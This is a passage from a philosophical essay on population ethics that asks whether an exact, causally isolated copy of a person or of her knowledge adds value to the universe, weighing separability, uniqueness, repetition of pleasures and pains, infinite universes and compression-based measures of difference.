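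But it is unclear whether the imagined observer remembers her earlier lives. If she remembers being Ana when she begins life as the distant Ana, her second life won't feel the same as the first, and she may well find it tedious. But no such person exists in case (c), and neither Ana finds anything tedious because she remembers living it before. If the observer forgets, she enjoys the second discovery as much as the first. She may still want variety when she looks at the whole sequence from outside, but then she already has the preference that the argument was supposed to justify.

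### Uniqueness

A copy might also add little because being the only one of its kind is itself valuable. In *Irreplaceable Value*, Bradford (2024) asks what we would lose if somebody destroyed the *Mona Lisa* or the sarcophagus of Tutankhamun. Artists might restore the amount of value in the world by making even more impressive works, but these would not fully replace what was lost. She explains irreplaceable value as intrinsic value that depends on good-making features that nothing else can acquire, and these features give us reasons to preserve and protect the thing. For example, a replica of the *Mona Lisa* painted this year could never have come from Leonardo's studio.

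The distant Ana is not a replica in this sense, because nobody made her by copying Ana. Her world has its own Leonardo, who painted its *Mona Lisa*. If Ana is irreplaceable because she is this particular person with this particular history, then the distant Ana is irreplaceable in the same way. Bradford's account then gives us a reason to protect both, and it counts against Dai's preference, since option A destroys 99 irreplaceable things.

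The copy would count for less if a different kind of uniqueness had value, that of being the only thing with a certain pattern. Suppose that Ana's life is worth 10 apart from this, and that being the only life of its kind adds 4. Without a copy, her life is worth 14. When the distant Ana exists, neither life is unique and the total is 20, so the copy adds only 6. This version of the diminishing view is coherent, but it implies that someone in another galaxy can make Ana's life a less valuable part of the universe just by living as she does. Since neither Ana came first, neither has a better claim to keep the extra 4. Even pebbles each differ in some detail, so uniqueness could at most increase the value of things that are already good.

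Forethought makes a similar point about achievements. Reaching the South Pole for the thousandth time seems less of an achievement than reaching it first, and a replica of Michelangelo's *David* seems worth less than the original. But the thousandth visitor can follow a known route, and the replica's maker can measure the original, whereas the distant Ana has to find each step of the proof herself.

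### Do repeated pleasures add anything?

Ben Bramble, a hedonist about well-being, argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) that a purely repeated pleasure, meaning one that feels no different from pleasures the person has already had, adds nothing in itself to the value of a life. He is responding to Fred Feldman's example of Porky, who lives in a pigsty for many years and gets great pleasure from obscene activities with the pigs, but has no friends and no interesting knowledge. If pleasure is all that matters, it seems Porky could be very well off, provided he lived long enough. Bramble replies that Porky's pleasures soon become repetitive, while love, art and learning keep offering pleasures that feel new. Learning algebra, for example, feels quite different from learning to ride a bicycle.

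One objection is that people enjoy coffee every morning, and the thousandth cup still seems to be worth something. Bramble replies that the thousandth cup often isn't an exact repetition, because the drinker has a more educated palate or more interesting company. When it is an exact repetition, he thinks its value is instrumental, because it wakes people up and keeps them going until something new happens. He accepts that variety prevents boredom, but thinks it also has value apart from that.

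In *Passé Pains*, Bramble extends the claim to suffering. Frequent flyers stop minding turbulence, although it is still uncomfortable, and many adults aren't bothered by injections. Bramble thinks they have realized that such pains no longer make their lives worse. Strictly speaking, he holds, it is bad for you that your life as a whole contains some pain of a given kind, and more of it makes no difference unless it changes in quality or has bad effects. He doesn't say that the first such pain is bad and that the second, which feels exactly like it, is harmless.

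Timmerman and Pereira (2019), in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, argue that Bramble's theory faces a dilemma. If only pleasures stop counting when they are repeated, the theory treats pleasure and pain in implausibly different ways and gives implausible advice about how to make a life go best. If pains stop counting too, a life of eternal pleasure can be no better for someone than a life of eternal suffering. They think Bramble can escape only by allowing repeated pleasures to count, but he would then lose what is distinctive about his theory and his answer to cases like Porky's.

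To illustrate the second problem, suppose two people have both felt a certain bliss and a certain agony by the age of fifty, and their lives so far have been equally good. One then feels exactly that bliss forever, and the other exactly that agony. If repetition adds nothing, good or bad, their lives are still equally good. Counting repeated pains but not repeated pleasures also produces strange results. If someone who had already felt every kind of pleasure open to her then had a thousand years of bliss and one familiar headache, only the headache would affect how good those years were.

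Bramble's answer in *Passé Pains* is that real suffering deepens or leads to despair, and so keeps producing new kinds of pain. He says this about animals in factory farms, and it is probably true of most long suffering, but it doesn't help with a case in which the pain is exactly the same each time. If a drug erased a patient's memory of each attack of pain, so that the hundredth felt just like the first, she would want the hundredth to stop as badly as she had wanted the first to stop, and would have just as good a reason.

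Even if Bramble is right, his claim doesn't apply to the distant Ana. On his theory, a person benefits from having some pleasure of a given kind in her life as a whole. The distant Ana's life contains the delight of proving the theorem once, so it benefits her as much as Ana's delight benefits Ana. Bramble's evidence also comes from people who have had the pain before themselves, whereas a nervous passenger on her first flight takes no comfort from knowing that somebody else has already felt every jolt.

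If we judged the universe as Bramble judges a life, only by whether it contains some experience of each kind, then hurting somebody would not make the universe worse if an exactly similar pain had occurred elsewhere. Bostrom raised this difficulty about torture.

### Nothing new to know

A ground specific to knowledge doesn't need this step from one life to many, because people already speak of what humanity as a whole knows. The argument is short:

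1. A state of knowing adds to the value of the world only if what it contains is not already known to somebody else.
2. The distant Ana never knows or discovers anything that Ana doesn't.
3. So the distant Ana's knowledge adds nothing to the value of a world that contains Ana.

Premise 2 is true by the definition of an exact copy, however long the two Anas live and however brilliant they are. Ten thousand exact copies of a great mathematician would together prove no more distinct theorems than one would. The argument is therefore stronger for copies than for ordinary students, who may make discoveries of their own.

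Premise 1 counts truths instead of knowers, so it has the drawbacks of counting that way. It also needs revising, because the two Anas prove the theorem at the same moment. Nobody knew the theorem before then, so the premise doesn't determine which of them adds nothing. The natural revision is to give the pair the value of a single discovery.

A more serious doubt is whether "already known" means anything across worlds that can never communicate. When Ana's student learns the theorem, it is already known because Ana published it in the community they share. But nobody the distant Ana could ever meet knows the theorem before she proves it, and her proof changes what people in her world can understand and build. The argument works only if we treat the knowledge of both worlds as one collection, though nobody has access to all of it.

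The same doubt arose for the student who didn't know a stranger had proved her theorem a century before. Suppose astronomers learned that an alien civilization, quite unlike ours and now extinct, had proved every theorem in our textbooks a billion years ago. Someone who counts each truth only once, no matter who knows it or when, would have to say that all of human mathematics had added nothing to the universe's knowledge. Most mathematicians would probably be disappointed but still think it was good that people worked these things out. If they are right, part of the value lies in understanding or achievement, and the distant Ana has as much of both as Ana does.

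Someone could keep premise 1 and accept what it implies about the aliens, but the argument's conclusion would still cover only the value of what the distant Ana knows. She also has friends, enjoys her work and dislikes toothache, and we have no reason to discount any of these just because she knows nothing new.

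## What is the case for counting every copy?

If Ana had never lived, the distant Ana's friendships would be just as good for her, and her toothaches just as bad. This suggests an argument for the linear view, on which two Anas are worth twice as much as one.

### Lives that never touch

Suppose that Ana's life, on its own, would make the universe better by 10. Then:

1. The distant Ana's life, on its own, would also make the universe better by 10, because it is exactly like Ana's.
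2. Neither Ana ever affects the other.
3. How much a life adds to the value of the universe doesn't depend on people who never affect it.
4. So the distant Ana adds 10 even though Ana exists, and the two together are worth 20.

Step 3 is a form of separability, the principle that the value of one life doesn't depend on what exists elsewhere. The principle is appealing because, as Forethought points out, it would be strange if the right choice between creating one population or another depended on how well the ancient Egyptians lived or how many aliens there are.

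Philosophers often state separability as a principle about rankings instead of amounts. If one population is better than another, it must still be better when we add the same unaffected people to both. This weaker principle is enough to rule out a discount for copies, provided that the values of very different lives simply add up. Suppose that Ana's life is worth 10 on its own, but a second Ana adds only 5. Tom is a sailor whose life is nothing like Ana's and is worth 9, so he and Ana together are worth 19. In an otherwise empty universe, it is better to add the distant Ana than Tom, by 10 to 9. But if the first Ana already exists, it is better to add Tom, by 19 to 15. The discount therefore violates the principle, because the ranking depends on whether someone exists whom neither Tom nor the distant Ana will ever meet.

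The same thing would happen if Tom's life were worth 9.99, unless the second Ana added at least 9.99. If his life were worth 10.01, the ranking would reverse only if she added more than 10.01. The ranking stays the same in all such cases only if she adds exactly 10. Anyone who discounts copies must therefore accept that whether to create Tom or the distant Ana can depend on what a mathematician in another galaxy is doing.

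They also have to give up the simplest theories of how to value populations. Forethought cites a proof by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that, given some standard technical assumptions, separability leaves only "critical-level" theories, which subtract a fixed amount from each person's well-being and add up the results. With a critical level of 2, Ana's life adds 8 and so does the distant Ana's. The total view, which adds up well-being without subtracting anything, is the critical-level theory with a level of zero.

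### Why a believer in variety may accept the cost

How much variety a life adds depends on which other lives there are, so someone who values variety for its own sake has already rejected step 3. Forethought regards this as a desirable feature of its theory. It argues that if perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, we would naturally think this relevant when deciding whether to create another replica or something new.

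That example involves trillions of replicas. Forethought's theory limits how much value each kind of experience can add to the universe, but the limit may be so high that copies count almost in full until there are a great many of them. One formula gives *n* copies a fraction *n*/(*N* + *n*) of the maximum, where *N* is the number of copies needed to reach half of it. The second copy then adds *N*/(*N* + 2) times as much as the first. If *N* is a trillion, the second copy adds less than the first by only about two parts in a trillion. Once a trillion copies exist, the next one adds about a quarter as much as the first.

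On this theory, the two Anas are worth almost exactly twice as much as one. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's draft, agrees in a reply to critics on his blog that two identical blissful beings are much better than one. So a person can value variety, reject separability and still give the distant Ana very nearly her full value.

Elliott Thornley raised another objection to valuing variety. Moving from a world of identical excellent lives to a more varied one can make some people worse off without making anyone better off. MacAskill answers that a strict rule against counting such changes as improvements would also rule out any value in art, nature or knowledge beyond their benefits to people. Someone who thinks a new theorem can improve the universe without improving anyone's life must reject that rule. But they could keep separability by valuing each instance of knowledge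 independently of the others.

More speculatively, Forethought suggests that the two Anas might be parts of a single life. Derek Parfit held that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. If this continuity doesn't require a causal connection, Ana is continuous with the distant Ana. Many people already reject separability within a life. But they usually do so because later parts of a life build on earlier ones, as when someone finishes a project she began in her youth, whereas nothing in the distant Ana's life builds on Ana's.

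Some of the discomfort about copies may be about how good their lives would be, rather than how to add lives up. A reader of MacAskill's reply suggested that friendship with a clone of oneself might be less valuable than friendship with someone different. If so, a universe full of one person's clones would be worse because the clones had worse lives. The reader was much less disturbed by the idea of an improved Earth, with all its different inhabitants, copied over and over. Case (c) is more like the copied Earth, since the distant Ana's friends differ from her as much as Ana's friends differ from Ana.

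### The goldfish

Schwitzgebel argues that copies add value without relying on separability. His question is whether we should hope that the universe is infinite. He begins with a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never interact with, and asks what we should want it to be like:

1. It would be better for the planet to have societies, with love, poetry and science, than to be a sterile rock.
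2. So large regions of the universe are probably good overall, since they will contain some flourishing lives.
3. Such a region is only finitely good, because enough suffering would make it worse than nothing.
4. More goodness is better than less, so an infinite universe is better than a finite one.

Schwitzgebel thinks that pleasure and pain in the universe may well balance, but that flourishing lives can be worth having even if they contain more suffering than pleasure. A more serious worry is that an infinite universe would eventually repeat itself. If repetitions add nothing, such a universe may be no better than a large finite one.

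This is why he compares a history that happens once with the same history happening twice or endlessly. To show that later runs add value, he uses the popular but false belief that goldfish remember things for only thirty seconds. He imagines a goldfish for which this is true, swimming two-minute laps of a ring-shaped pool. On every lap it passes the same reeds and stones, and is delighted to meet the same fish coming the other way, which it takes for a stranger. Everything it does and feels is exactly the same each time.

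Schwitzgebel thinks that if we stopped the fish mid-lap and explained all this to it, it would still want to see what was around the next bend. He thinks we would harm it by not letting it go on, however many laps it had already swum. So another lap is good even though it repeats the earlier ones. If the same is true of the universe, another run of history is good too, and both the equal-value view and the loss view are false.

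He allows that the first run may be special, and that later runs may make it less valuable by ending its uniqueness. If this loss is smaller than the value of the new run, two runs are better than one but not twice as good. He therefore thinks we should still hope for an infinite universe.

The goldfish example doesn't support the discount, though. The goldfish has as much to lose on its thousandth lap as on its second, so if the example shows anything about amounts, it favours the linear view. Schwitzgebel's preference for the diminishing view comes entirely from what he concedes about uniqueness.

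The goldfish example is also better evidence about ending copies than about creating them. The fish already exists and wants to keep swimming, whereas if history ends after one run, nobody is left who wants another. The example counts against shutting down 99 of Dai's simulations, whose inhabitants are in the middle of their lives. To conclude that creating the distant Ana would be good, we also have to assume that starting a good life adds value as continuing one does, and some people who would never stop the goldfish would deny that.

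Intuitions about whole universes may also count against counting every copy. In the post *Population ethics and the value of variety*, the writer finds it hard to care much more about a hundred identical copies of our universe than about one. But most people would probably find it just as hard to care a hundred times as much about a hundred different universes, so the difficulty may reflect the limits of sympathy rather than a judgement about copies.

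### Would Ana want to prove the theorem again?

The goldfish enjoys its laps but doesn't discover anything, so testing whether the argument extends to knowledge takes a different example. Suppose Ana forgets her proof every night and proves the theorem again the next day, with the same false starts. On the tenth morning, a friend tells her what has been happening. The goldfish had no use for the news that it had already been around the next bend, because it wanted to see what was there now, but Ana might welcome her friend's news and ask to see the proof.

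If she only wants to know whether the theorem is true, or to understand why, she can probably look in her notebook instead of working another day. She loses something by stopping only if she wants to work the proof out for herself, as someone might want to redo a crossword they have forgotten. So the goldfish argument extends fairly well to the activity of discovery, if that is good for its own sake, but it gives no reason to think that a tenth proof adds to what people know.

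The distant Ana has more to lose than the forgetful one because no notebook in her world contains the proof. If someone stopped her, she would miss the discovery and might never know the theorem. That would be bad for her, just as stopping the goldfish is bad for the goldfish. But someone who counts each known truth once can agree and still hold that the universe would contain just as much knowledge without her.

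### Identical misery

Anyone who thinks that identical happy lives add nothing also has to say something about identical miserable ones:

1. If copies of a happy life add no value because they are repetitions, copies of a miserable life make nothing worse, for the same reason.
2. But a second miserable life makes the universe worse, even if it is an exact copy of the first.
3. So being a repetition isn't enough to stop a happy life from adding value.

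Premise 2 is hard to deny. Pain hurts just as much even if someone in another galaxy is in exactly the same pain. If a rescuer could end one of two identical torments, the fact that the other would continue would not excuse doing nothing.

The diminishing view has a similar problem if later copies eventually count for very little. By default, Forethought's theory treats happiness and suffering alike, so if there is already enough suffering of some kind, adding more makes almost no difference. The theory can then imply that adding any amount of that suffering, along with one barely good life, is better than doing nothing. Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers the theory's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

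Forethought replies that any theory that limits how bad the universe can be has a similar problem. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. You can press a button that adds one barely good life in the first case and a trillion miserable lives in the second. Say the good life is worth 0.01, and the miserable lives lower the total by only 0.001 because it is already near its limit. The expected change is 0.5 × 0.01 − 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0045, so someone who maximizes expected value should press the button. The problem therefore isn't unique to theories about variety, but that doesn't make the conclusion any easier to accept. Counting all suffering in full avoids the conclusion, but it requires letting a minuscule chance of enough suffering outweigh almost anything else.

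The equal-value view also has odd consequences for animal welfare. Suppose farms raise 500 billion shrimp a year, but a shrimp can live only ten billion meaningfully different lives. At least 98% of the shrimp are then duplicates, and on this view their suffering adds nothing. Improving a tenth of the farms would do almost no good, because the same bad lives would continue in the others. It would be better to make all the farms identical, because if every shrimp lived the same life, the suffering of trillions would be no worse than that of one.

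One writer on animal welfare has proposed this and seems to be serious, defending the reasoning against objectors and listing the research needed to test it. But the writer admits that the number of different lives is a guess, and that torturing two identical people seems worse than torturing one. Real shrimp are also unlikely to be exact copies, because no two of them see the same things all day, so the proposal depends on ignoring small differences between lives. With exact copies, however, the equal-value view leads to the same conclusion, which is a good reason to reject that view for suffering.

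### Do only goods need variety?

A defender of the equal-value view might reject premise 1 and say that repetition reduces the value of goods but not the badness of evils. Intuition gives some support for treating them differently. Forethought imagines one hell in which everyone suffers a different torture and another in which everyone is an exact copy of the worst-off person in the first. It leans towards thinking the varied hell is worse, but is more confident that a variety of happy lives is better. Dante's hell is varied, but partly so that the punishments fit the sins, and repetition is part of the horror for Sisyphus, who must push a boulder up a hill forever.

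Counting repeated evils in full while discounting repeated goods has a strange result, however. Suppose that the good things in Ana's life are worth 10 and the pains are worth −4, so that her life is well worth living. As exact copies of her are added, the totals come out like this:

| Number of Anas | Evils, counted in full | Total if repeated goods add nothing | Total if each repetition of the goods adds half as much as the one before |
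| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | −8 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | −12 | −2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | −16 | −6 | 2.75 |
| 5 | −20 | −10 | about −0.6 |

If repeated goods add nothing but repeated bads still count in full, a universe with three copies of Ana is worse than an empty one, even though all three are glad to be alive. If each repeated good adds half as much as the one before, five copies are needed to make the universe worse than an empty one. By the same reasoning, an infinite universe full of good lives could be infinitely bad.

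One can avoid this problem by discounting whole lives instead of the goods within them. A copy of a life would count for less if the life is good overall, and in full if it is bad overall. A second Ana could then never make things worse. But Ana's happiness is good for her just as her pain is bad for her, and it is unclear why only the happiness should have to be new to count in full.

The difference is easier to defend for knowledge, because the opposite of knowledge is ignorance or error rather than pain. If Ana and the distant Ana both believed the same falsehood about prime numbers, it is far from obvious that the second mistake would make the universe worse in itself by as much as the first. So someone can count every pleasure and pain in full and still hold that repeated knowledge adds nothing. The argument from suffering strongly supports counting copies of people who feel things,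 but it doesn't refute this narrower position.

### What if everyone already has duplicates?

Ana may have copies whether or not anybody sets out to make one. Schwitzgebel thinks the universe is plausibly infinite, since astronomers have found no sign that space curves back on itself, and an edge would require new laws about what happens to particles there. Given endless time, he argues, particles moving at random would eventually form a near-duplicate of our whole galaxy. If so, the equal-value view seems to imply that none of our lives adds anything:

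1. Every human life has duplicates elsewhere, whatever we do.
2. On the equal-value view, a life adds nothing if a duplicate of it exists elsewhere.
3. So on the equal-value view, no human life adds anything to the value of the universe.

Bostrom used similar cosmology to argue that two identical brains have two experiences. This argument applies even if he is right, because it concerns how much the second experience is worth.

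A defender might reply that the duplicates aren't exact. Knutzen notes in *Every History* that exact repetition may never happen if matter can vary continuously, although one argument from quantum physics suggests that it must. But this reply doesn't help much, because the value of Ana's life would then depend on some particle being out of place by less than the width of a proton.

A better reply is that the linear view also has a problem with infinite universes. Bostrom (2011) explains in *Infinite Ethics* that if the universe contains infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad ones, adding or removing a finite number changes neither total. On the simplest way of adding up value, ending world hunger would be no better than causing a famine.

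However, someone who counts every copy can try to repair their view by comparing universes place by place. Bostrom discusses a rule of this kind that Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed. Imagine two universes with the same endless row of planets. In the first, an Ana whose life is worth 10 lives on every planet. The second is the same except that one planet is empty:

- First universe: 10, 10, 10, 10, …
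- Second universe: 10, 0, 10, 10, …

Both totals are infinite, but in any finite group of planets that includes the empty one, the first universe's total is 10 higher, so the rule ranks it as better. The rule cannot rank two universes when each is better than the other in infinitely many places, and Bostrom thinks none of the available fixes is fully satisfactory. Still, the rule gives the right answer about the missing Ana.

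The equal-value view can't use this rule to get the same answer. Any group of planets with at least one Ana is worth 10, so the missing Ana makes no difference once the group is large enough. The diminishing view does better if the discount has a limit. If every Ana after the first adds 5, the first universe is worth 5 more. If each adds half as much as the one before, the difference shrinks towards zero as we include more planets.

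Forethought's theory has this last problem, because infinitely many copies would already have brought each kind of experience to its maximum. Forethought considers using a number system that includes infinitely small quantities, so that another copy would still add something. But that addition would be infinitely small, much less than most people think a life is worth.

Knutzen offers a different answer. Suppose that you can easily help Ayumi, and that your duplicates help her duplicates in two-thirds of cases. The laws of physics fix this proportion, and your choice doesn't change it. You should obviously help anyway. Knutzen concludes that if the universe is infinite like this, we can't make it better as a whole, but we can improve our own part of it. We may also have reasons that aren't about promoting value. For example, a father who comforts his crying daughter is responding to her,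 and needn't think he is improving the universe.

A defender of the equal-value view could borrow this answer to say that Ana's life adds its full value to our part of the universe, where nobody is exactly like her. This fits our everyday judgements, but it makes a copy's value depend on where we draw the boundary of our part. The distant Ana would add nothing if she lived just inside it, but would count in full to her neighbours if she lived just outside. In a discussion of *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos* (2023), a blog version of Schwitzgebel's argument, one reader proposed that happiness adds up only within a community. Another pointed out that people on a distant planet could dismiss Earth in the same way.

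### Minds that know everything worth knowing

None of these arguments starts from the value of knowledge. The philosopher John Leslie comes closest to an argument that does. In his book *Infinite Minds* (2001), he suggests that reality consists of infinitely many minds, each of which knows everything, or almost everything, worth knowing, and that our universe is a pattern in the thoughts of one of them. He takes from Plato the idea that such minds might exist simply because their existence would be good.

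In *Infinity and the Problem of Evil* (2019), Leslie argues that a good and all-powerful God would have created infinitely many minds with knowledge like God's, whereas theologians have traditionally held that God knows everything worth knowing and that God's existence is all the good there needs to be. Leslie thinks a few trillion minds would not be enough, because each one's existence would be "just as much worth possessing, no matter how many others existed". This applies the idea behind separability to minds whose worth comes from what they know.

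Leslie considers the objection that a single such mind already has infinite value, which no further mind could increase. He replies that if that were so, adding ninety-nine minds in infinite agony to one already suffering it would make matters no worse, and it would be no tragedy if all the knowing minds but one suddenly vanished. He also rejects the worry that so much repetition would be boring, since a sunset isn't boring just because several people are watching it.

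Another objection is that no two things can be exactly alike, so there could be only one mind that knows everything. Leslie suggests that each additional mind could lack a different tiny part of that knowledge. It would still know infinitely many things, just as an infinite line of apples is still infinite after someone has eaten five. He introduces these differences only so that there can be many minds, not because he thinks they make the minds more valuable.

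If we count distinct truths, a second mind that knows everything adds nothing to the first. Leslie has to count knowers instead, on the grounds that each mind benefits from what it knows. Someone who counts truths can accept that the second mind benefits and still deny that it adds to the universe's knowledge. Imagining that the minds vanish doesn't settle which to count, because we would lose their enjoyment as well as their knowledge. Leslie also allows that the duty to create such a mind may be weaker than the duty not to destroy one, so our horror at losing one may lead us to overestimate the reason to create another.

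A purer test would leave the second mind existing and just as contented, but take away everything it knows. Leslie thinks these minds are valuable because of their knowledge, so he would presumably consider this an enormous loss. Someone who counts each truth once would think the universe had lost no knowledge, because the first mind still knows everything. Most people would probably think the change was very bad for the second mind, but may find it harder to say whether the universe was worse in any other way. We couldn't learn much about the value of discovery from either answer, because minds that have always known everything have never discovered anything.

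## How different must a copy become before it adds value?

On the linear view, the tiny gaps in what Leslie's minds know don't affect how much value each mind adds, because even an exact copy counts in full. But anyone who thinks an exact copy adds little or nothing has to say how much a copy adds once it begins to differ from the original.

Copies usually come to differ as in case (d). By the first evening, Ana and her copy have had different conversations and ideas. Forty years later they may have little in common except their youth. Perhaps the copy counted in full as soon as anything about her was different, or only once she had become different enough, or perhaps her value grew gradually as the two women became less alike.

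### One electron

Suppose that Ana's life is worth 10, that an exact copy adds nothing, and that any difference at all makes a copy count in full. Her distant copy lives exactly as she does until, one afternoon, an electron in the copy's left thumbnail takes a slightly different path. Nobody notices, and nothing else changes. But the copy is no longer exact, so the two lives together are now worth 20 instead of 10. This tiny change has added as much value as a whole happy life. If both lives had been miserable, it would have been as bad as adding another miserable life.

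The same thing happens with Dai's simulations. If exact copies add nothing, shutting down 99 of the hundred is harmless. But if a programmer had first put a dot on a wall nobody would ever look at, in a different place in each simulation, shutting down the 99 would destroy 99 worlds' worth of value.

It also matters when the difference appears. Suppose the electron moves when both Anas are eighty. If value belongs to whole lives, the eighty years they lived alike now count twice, so an event in old age doubles the value of a childhood. If value belongs to moments, only what happens after the electron moves counts twice. This is easier to believe, but whether the distant Ana's delight on her eightieth birthday adds any value still depends on whether an electron in her thumbnail has moved.

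Counting only differences in the mind would rule out the thumbnail but not a faint itch that lasts one second, which is hardly more important than the electron.

The blog post *Unique Entity Ethics Solves the Repugnant Conclusion* (2021) claims that many identical instances of a person matter exactly as much as one. It also raises an objection to its own view, that it is "silly" for one electron to take a copy's moral worth from 0 to 1, and that the same can be said about every later electron. Any threshold that a copy must cross before it counts has this problem. Suppose a copy counts in full once she has a thousand memories that the original lacks. The first 999 add nothing, and the thousandth adds her full value, even if it is a memory of something as trivial as losing a bus ticket.

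A defender could reply that the threshold is vague, as it is for baldness, so no particular memory makes the difference. This is coherent, but it means that for a while it is unclear whether the copy is worth 0 or 10. The reply wouldn't help someone who had to decide during that time whether to shut her down. In particular, they couldn't treat her as worth 5.

If we are counting distinct truths, Ana's copy adds nothing until she proves something that nobody else knows, and then she adds the value of a new theorem. This threshold is less arbitrary than one set at her thousandth memory, which doesn't complete anything, because the last line of a proof completes it even if the line is short.

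### A matter of degree

*Unique Entity Ethics* concludes that the value a copy adds must rise continuously with its difference from the original. It suggests that a person and a slightly different copy might together count as 1.001 people, or maybe 1.5. It supports this with the example of a drug that erases your memory of the day while you sleep. You would probably find this unpleasant, but you wouldn't think you were about to die, and few people would call giving it to someone murder. The post argues that we therefore already treat somebody who differs from a surviving person by only a few hours of memories as less than a full person.

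The comparison leaves out the future. Someone who takes the drug wakes up the next morning and may live another fifty years. If somebody kills Ana's copy a day after the two separate, one woman will live those fifty years instead of two. The drug case suggests that losing a day's memories isn't very bad, but it doesn't show that the second woman's next fifty years are worth little, especially since they will be less and less like Ana's. It also doesn't show that the forgotten day had no value, because a day of agony would have been bad even if nobody remembered it.

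Continuity is also compatible with almost any answer about how much value a particular copy adds. Suppose a copy has the fraction 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*) of full value after a time *t* apart, where *h* is the time she takes to gain half of it. If *h* is one minute, she has 99.9% of full value after ten minutes. If *h* is ten years, she has about 0.02% after a day. Both functions are continuous, so continuity alone doesn't support the post's claim that near-identical copies matter only slightly more than one.

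Another problem arises with more than two people. The post proposes a function that calculates the value someone adds from how much she differs from a similar person. Suppose the first person counted adds 1, and each later person adds her distance from the most similar person already counted, up to a maximum of 1. Bea is halfway between Ana and Cleo, so she is 0.5 from each, and they are 1 from each other. If we count Ana, then Bea, then Cleo, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. If we count Ana, then Cleo, then Bea, it is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The same three women can't have two different total values, so we need a measure of how varied the whole group is.

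A commenter on the post, under the name Donald, found a worse result. Suppose a million people live in a dystopia, and their lives are all bad in the same way except that each has a different small joy. If each life is worth −10 without its joy and −9 with it, and the different joys make each person after the first count as a hundredth of a person, the total is about −90,000. If we take all the joys away, the lives become identical and count only once, for a total of −10. Under the theory, making everybody worse off is therefore an improvement. Counting bad lives in full, however similar they are, would avoid this result, but it would contradict the post's claim that identical instances always matter exactly as much as one.

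### Compressing two lives

Some contributors to the LessWrong discussions of copying suggested measuring a whole group of minds by how far a description of it can be shortened. On this view, the value of two minds is perhaps like the space they would take up on a computer that stores duplicate files only once.

The mathematical version uses Kolmogorov complexity. K(*x*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces *x*. K(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when it has *x* to work from. For a pair:

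K(*x*, *y*) ≈ K(*x*) + K(*y*|*x*)

The difference between the two sides is tiny compared with the lengths. If *y* is an exact copy of *x*, the second term is only the length of an instruction such as "print that again", so K(*x*, *x*) ≈ K(*x*).

Suppose it takes a trillion bits to describe everything that Ana does, thinks and feels in eighty years. Some second lives would add roughly this much:

| Second life | Extra bits |
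| --- | --- |
| An exact copy | A few dozen at most |
| The same life with one extra itch | Fewer than 100 |
| The same first forty years, then forty unrelated ones | About 500 billion |

The itch adds so little because the program only has to specify where and when it happens, and picking one second out of eighty years takes about 31 bits. So no trivial event can double the total. Counting *y* first gives K(*y*) + K(*x*|*y*), which is nearly the same total, so the order of counting doesn't matter.

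But the measure gives a value for the pair, not for each person. One reader argued that because humans are so similar, the last spotted owl is worth more than the ten-billionth human. Another asked how to tell which human is the ten-billionth, and whether we should choose her by lottery. If we ask what each person adds to all the others, anyone with an exact copy adds almost nothing. This is true of both Ana and the distant Ana, but losing both would be a great loss, so it would be a mistake to conclude that either is worthless.

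### Which differences matter?

Random noise is the main problem for the compression measure, because it has no pattern that would allow a shorter description. A page of 3,000 random letters takes about 14,000 bits (3,000 × log₂ 26), while 3,000 letters of ordinary prose compress to less than half of that. By this measure, a page of random letters would add more value than a page of Ana's proof. One LessWrong reader pointed out that a cloud of gas in thermal equilibrium has maximum complexity. Describing the position of every air molecule in Ana's office would take more bits than all the books ever printed. So if we described two Anas and their surroundings in full detail, nearly all the difference between the two descriptions would come from the air.

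The measure also undervalues some differences. Imagine a simulated Ana whose life is fully determined by a program and its starting data. A programmer copies the simulation and changes one number in the data, and the copied Ana becomes a painter instead of a mathematician. The original program and data, with that one change, are enough to produce the painter's whole life, so by this measure the copy adds only a few bits.

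Mathematical knowledge has the same problem. A short program can check every possible proof in order of length until it finds one that proves Ana's theorem. Given the statement of the theorem and the rules of logic, her proof therefore adds almost no information in this sense, even if mathematicians had looked for it for centuries.

Several readers preferred to measure a thing's value by how much computation it would take to recreate it. This works better for proofs, because a short program that finds one might have to run for longer than the age of the universe. It also gives little value to random letters, since a computer can print them straight from a list. But one of these readers admitted that a program can also take a very long time to compute something boring. For example, a computer could spend a century working out a trillion digits that aren't worth knowing.

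We therefore have to decide which differences matter before we measure them, much as Talbot had to separate interesting topics from boring ones. The important differences for someone who values lives are probably in what people do and feel and whom they love, while for someone who values knowledge they are in what people understand. A copy can differ greatly in one of these ways and hardly at all in the other. Ana's copy might spend forty years on another problem and fail to solve it, so that she has a very different life but adds no new truth. Or she might live almost exactly as Ana does but notice a corollary that Ana missed, which would add a new truth to what people know.

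### Twenty attempts at one problem

Suppose there are twenty copies of Ana, each with a 10% chance of solving a certain problem. If they all have the same ideas at the same moment, either all of them solve it or none do, so the chance that anybody solves it is 10%, the same as with one Ana. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%.

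Divergence doesn't change the expected number of copies who succeed, which is 20 × 0.1 = 2 either way. In lockstep, this average comes from a 10% chance of twenty successes. With independent attempts, one, two or three successes are all fairly likely. The copies could also each work on a different problem, as the copy in case (d) does. If they have a 10% chance with these problems too, the results are:

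| | Lockstep | Independent, same problem | Independent, twenty problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of successful copies | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected number of distinct discoveries | 0.1 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Expected value if each repeat of a discovery adds half as much as the one before | 0.2 | 1.28 | 2 |

Someone who values each discovery as an achievement for the person who makes it should count successful copies, and so rate the three arrangements equally. Someone who counts each truth only once will instead think the second arrangement is almost nine times as good as the first, and the third better still.

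The gain from 0.1 to 0.88 is instrumental. A discovery may be good for its own sake, but independence helps only by making the discovery more likely, just as keeping photocopies in different towns makes a proof more likely to survive. To test whether independence has value of its own, suppose that twenty copies in lockstep all solve the problem, and that another twenty, working independently, happen to solve it in exactly the same way. It is hard to see what makes the second group better.

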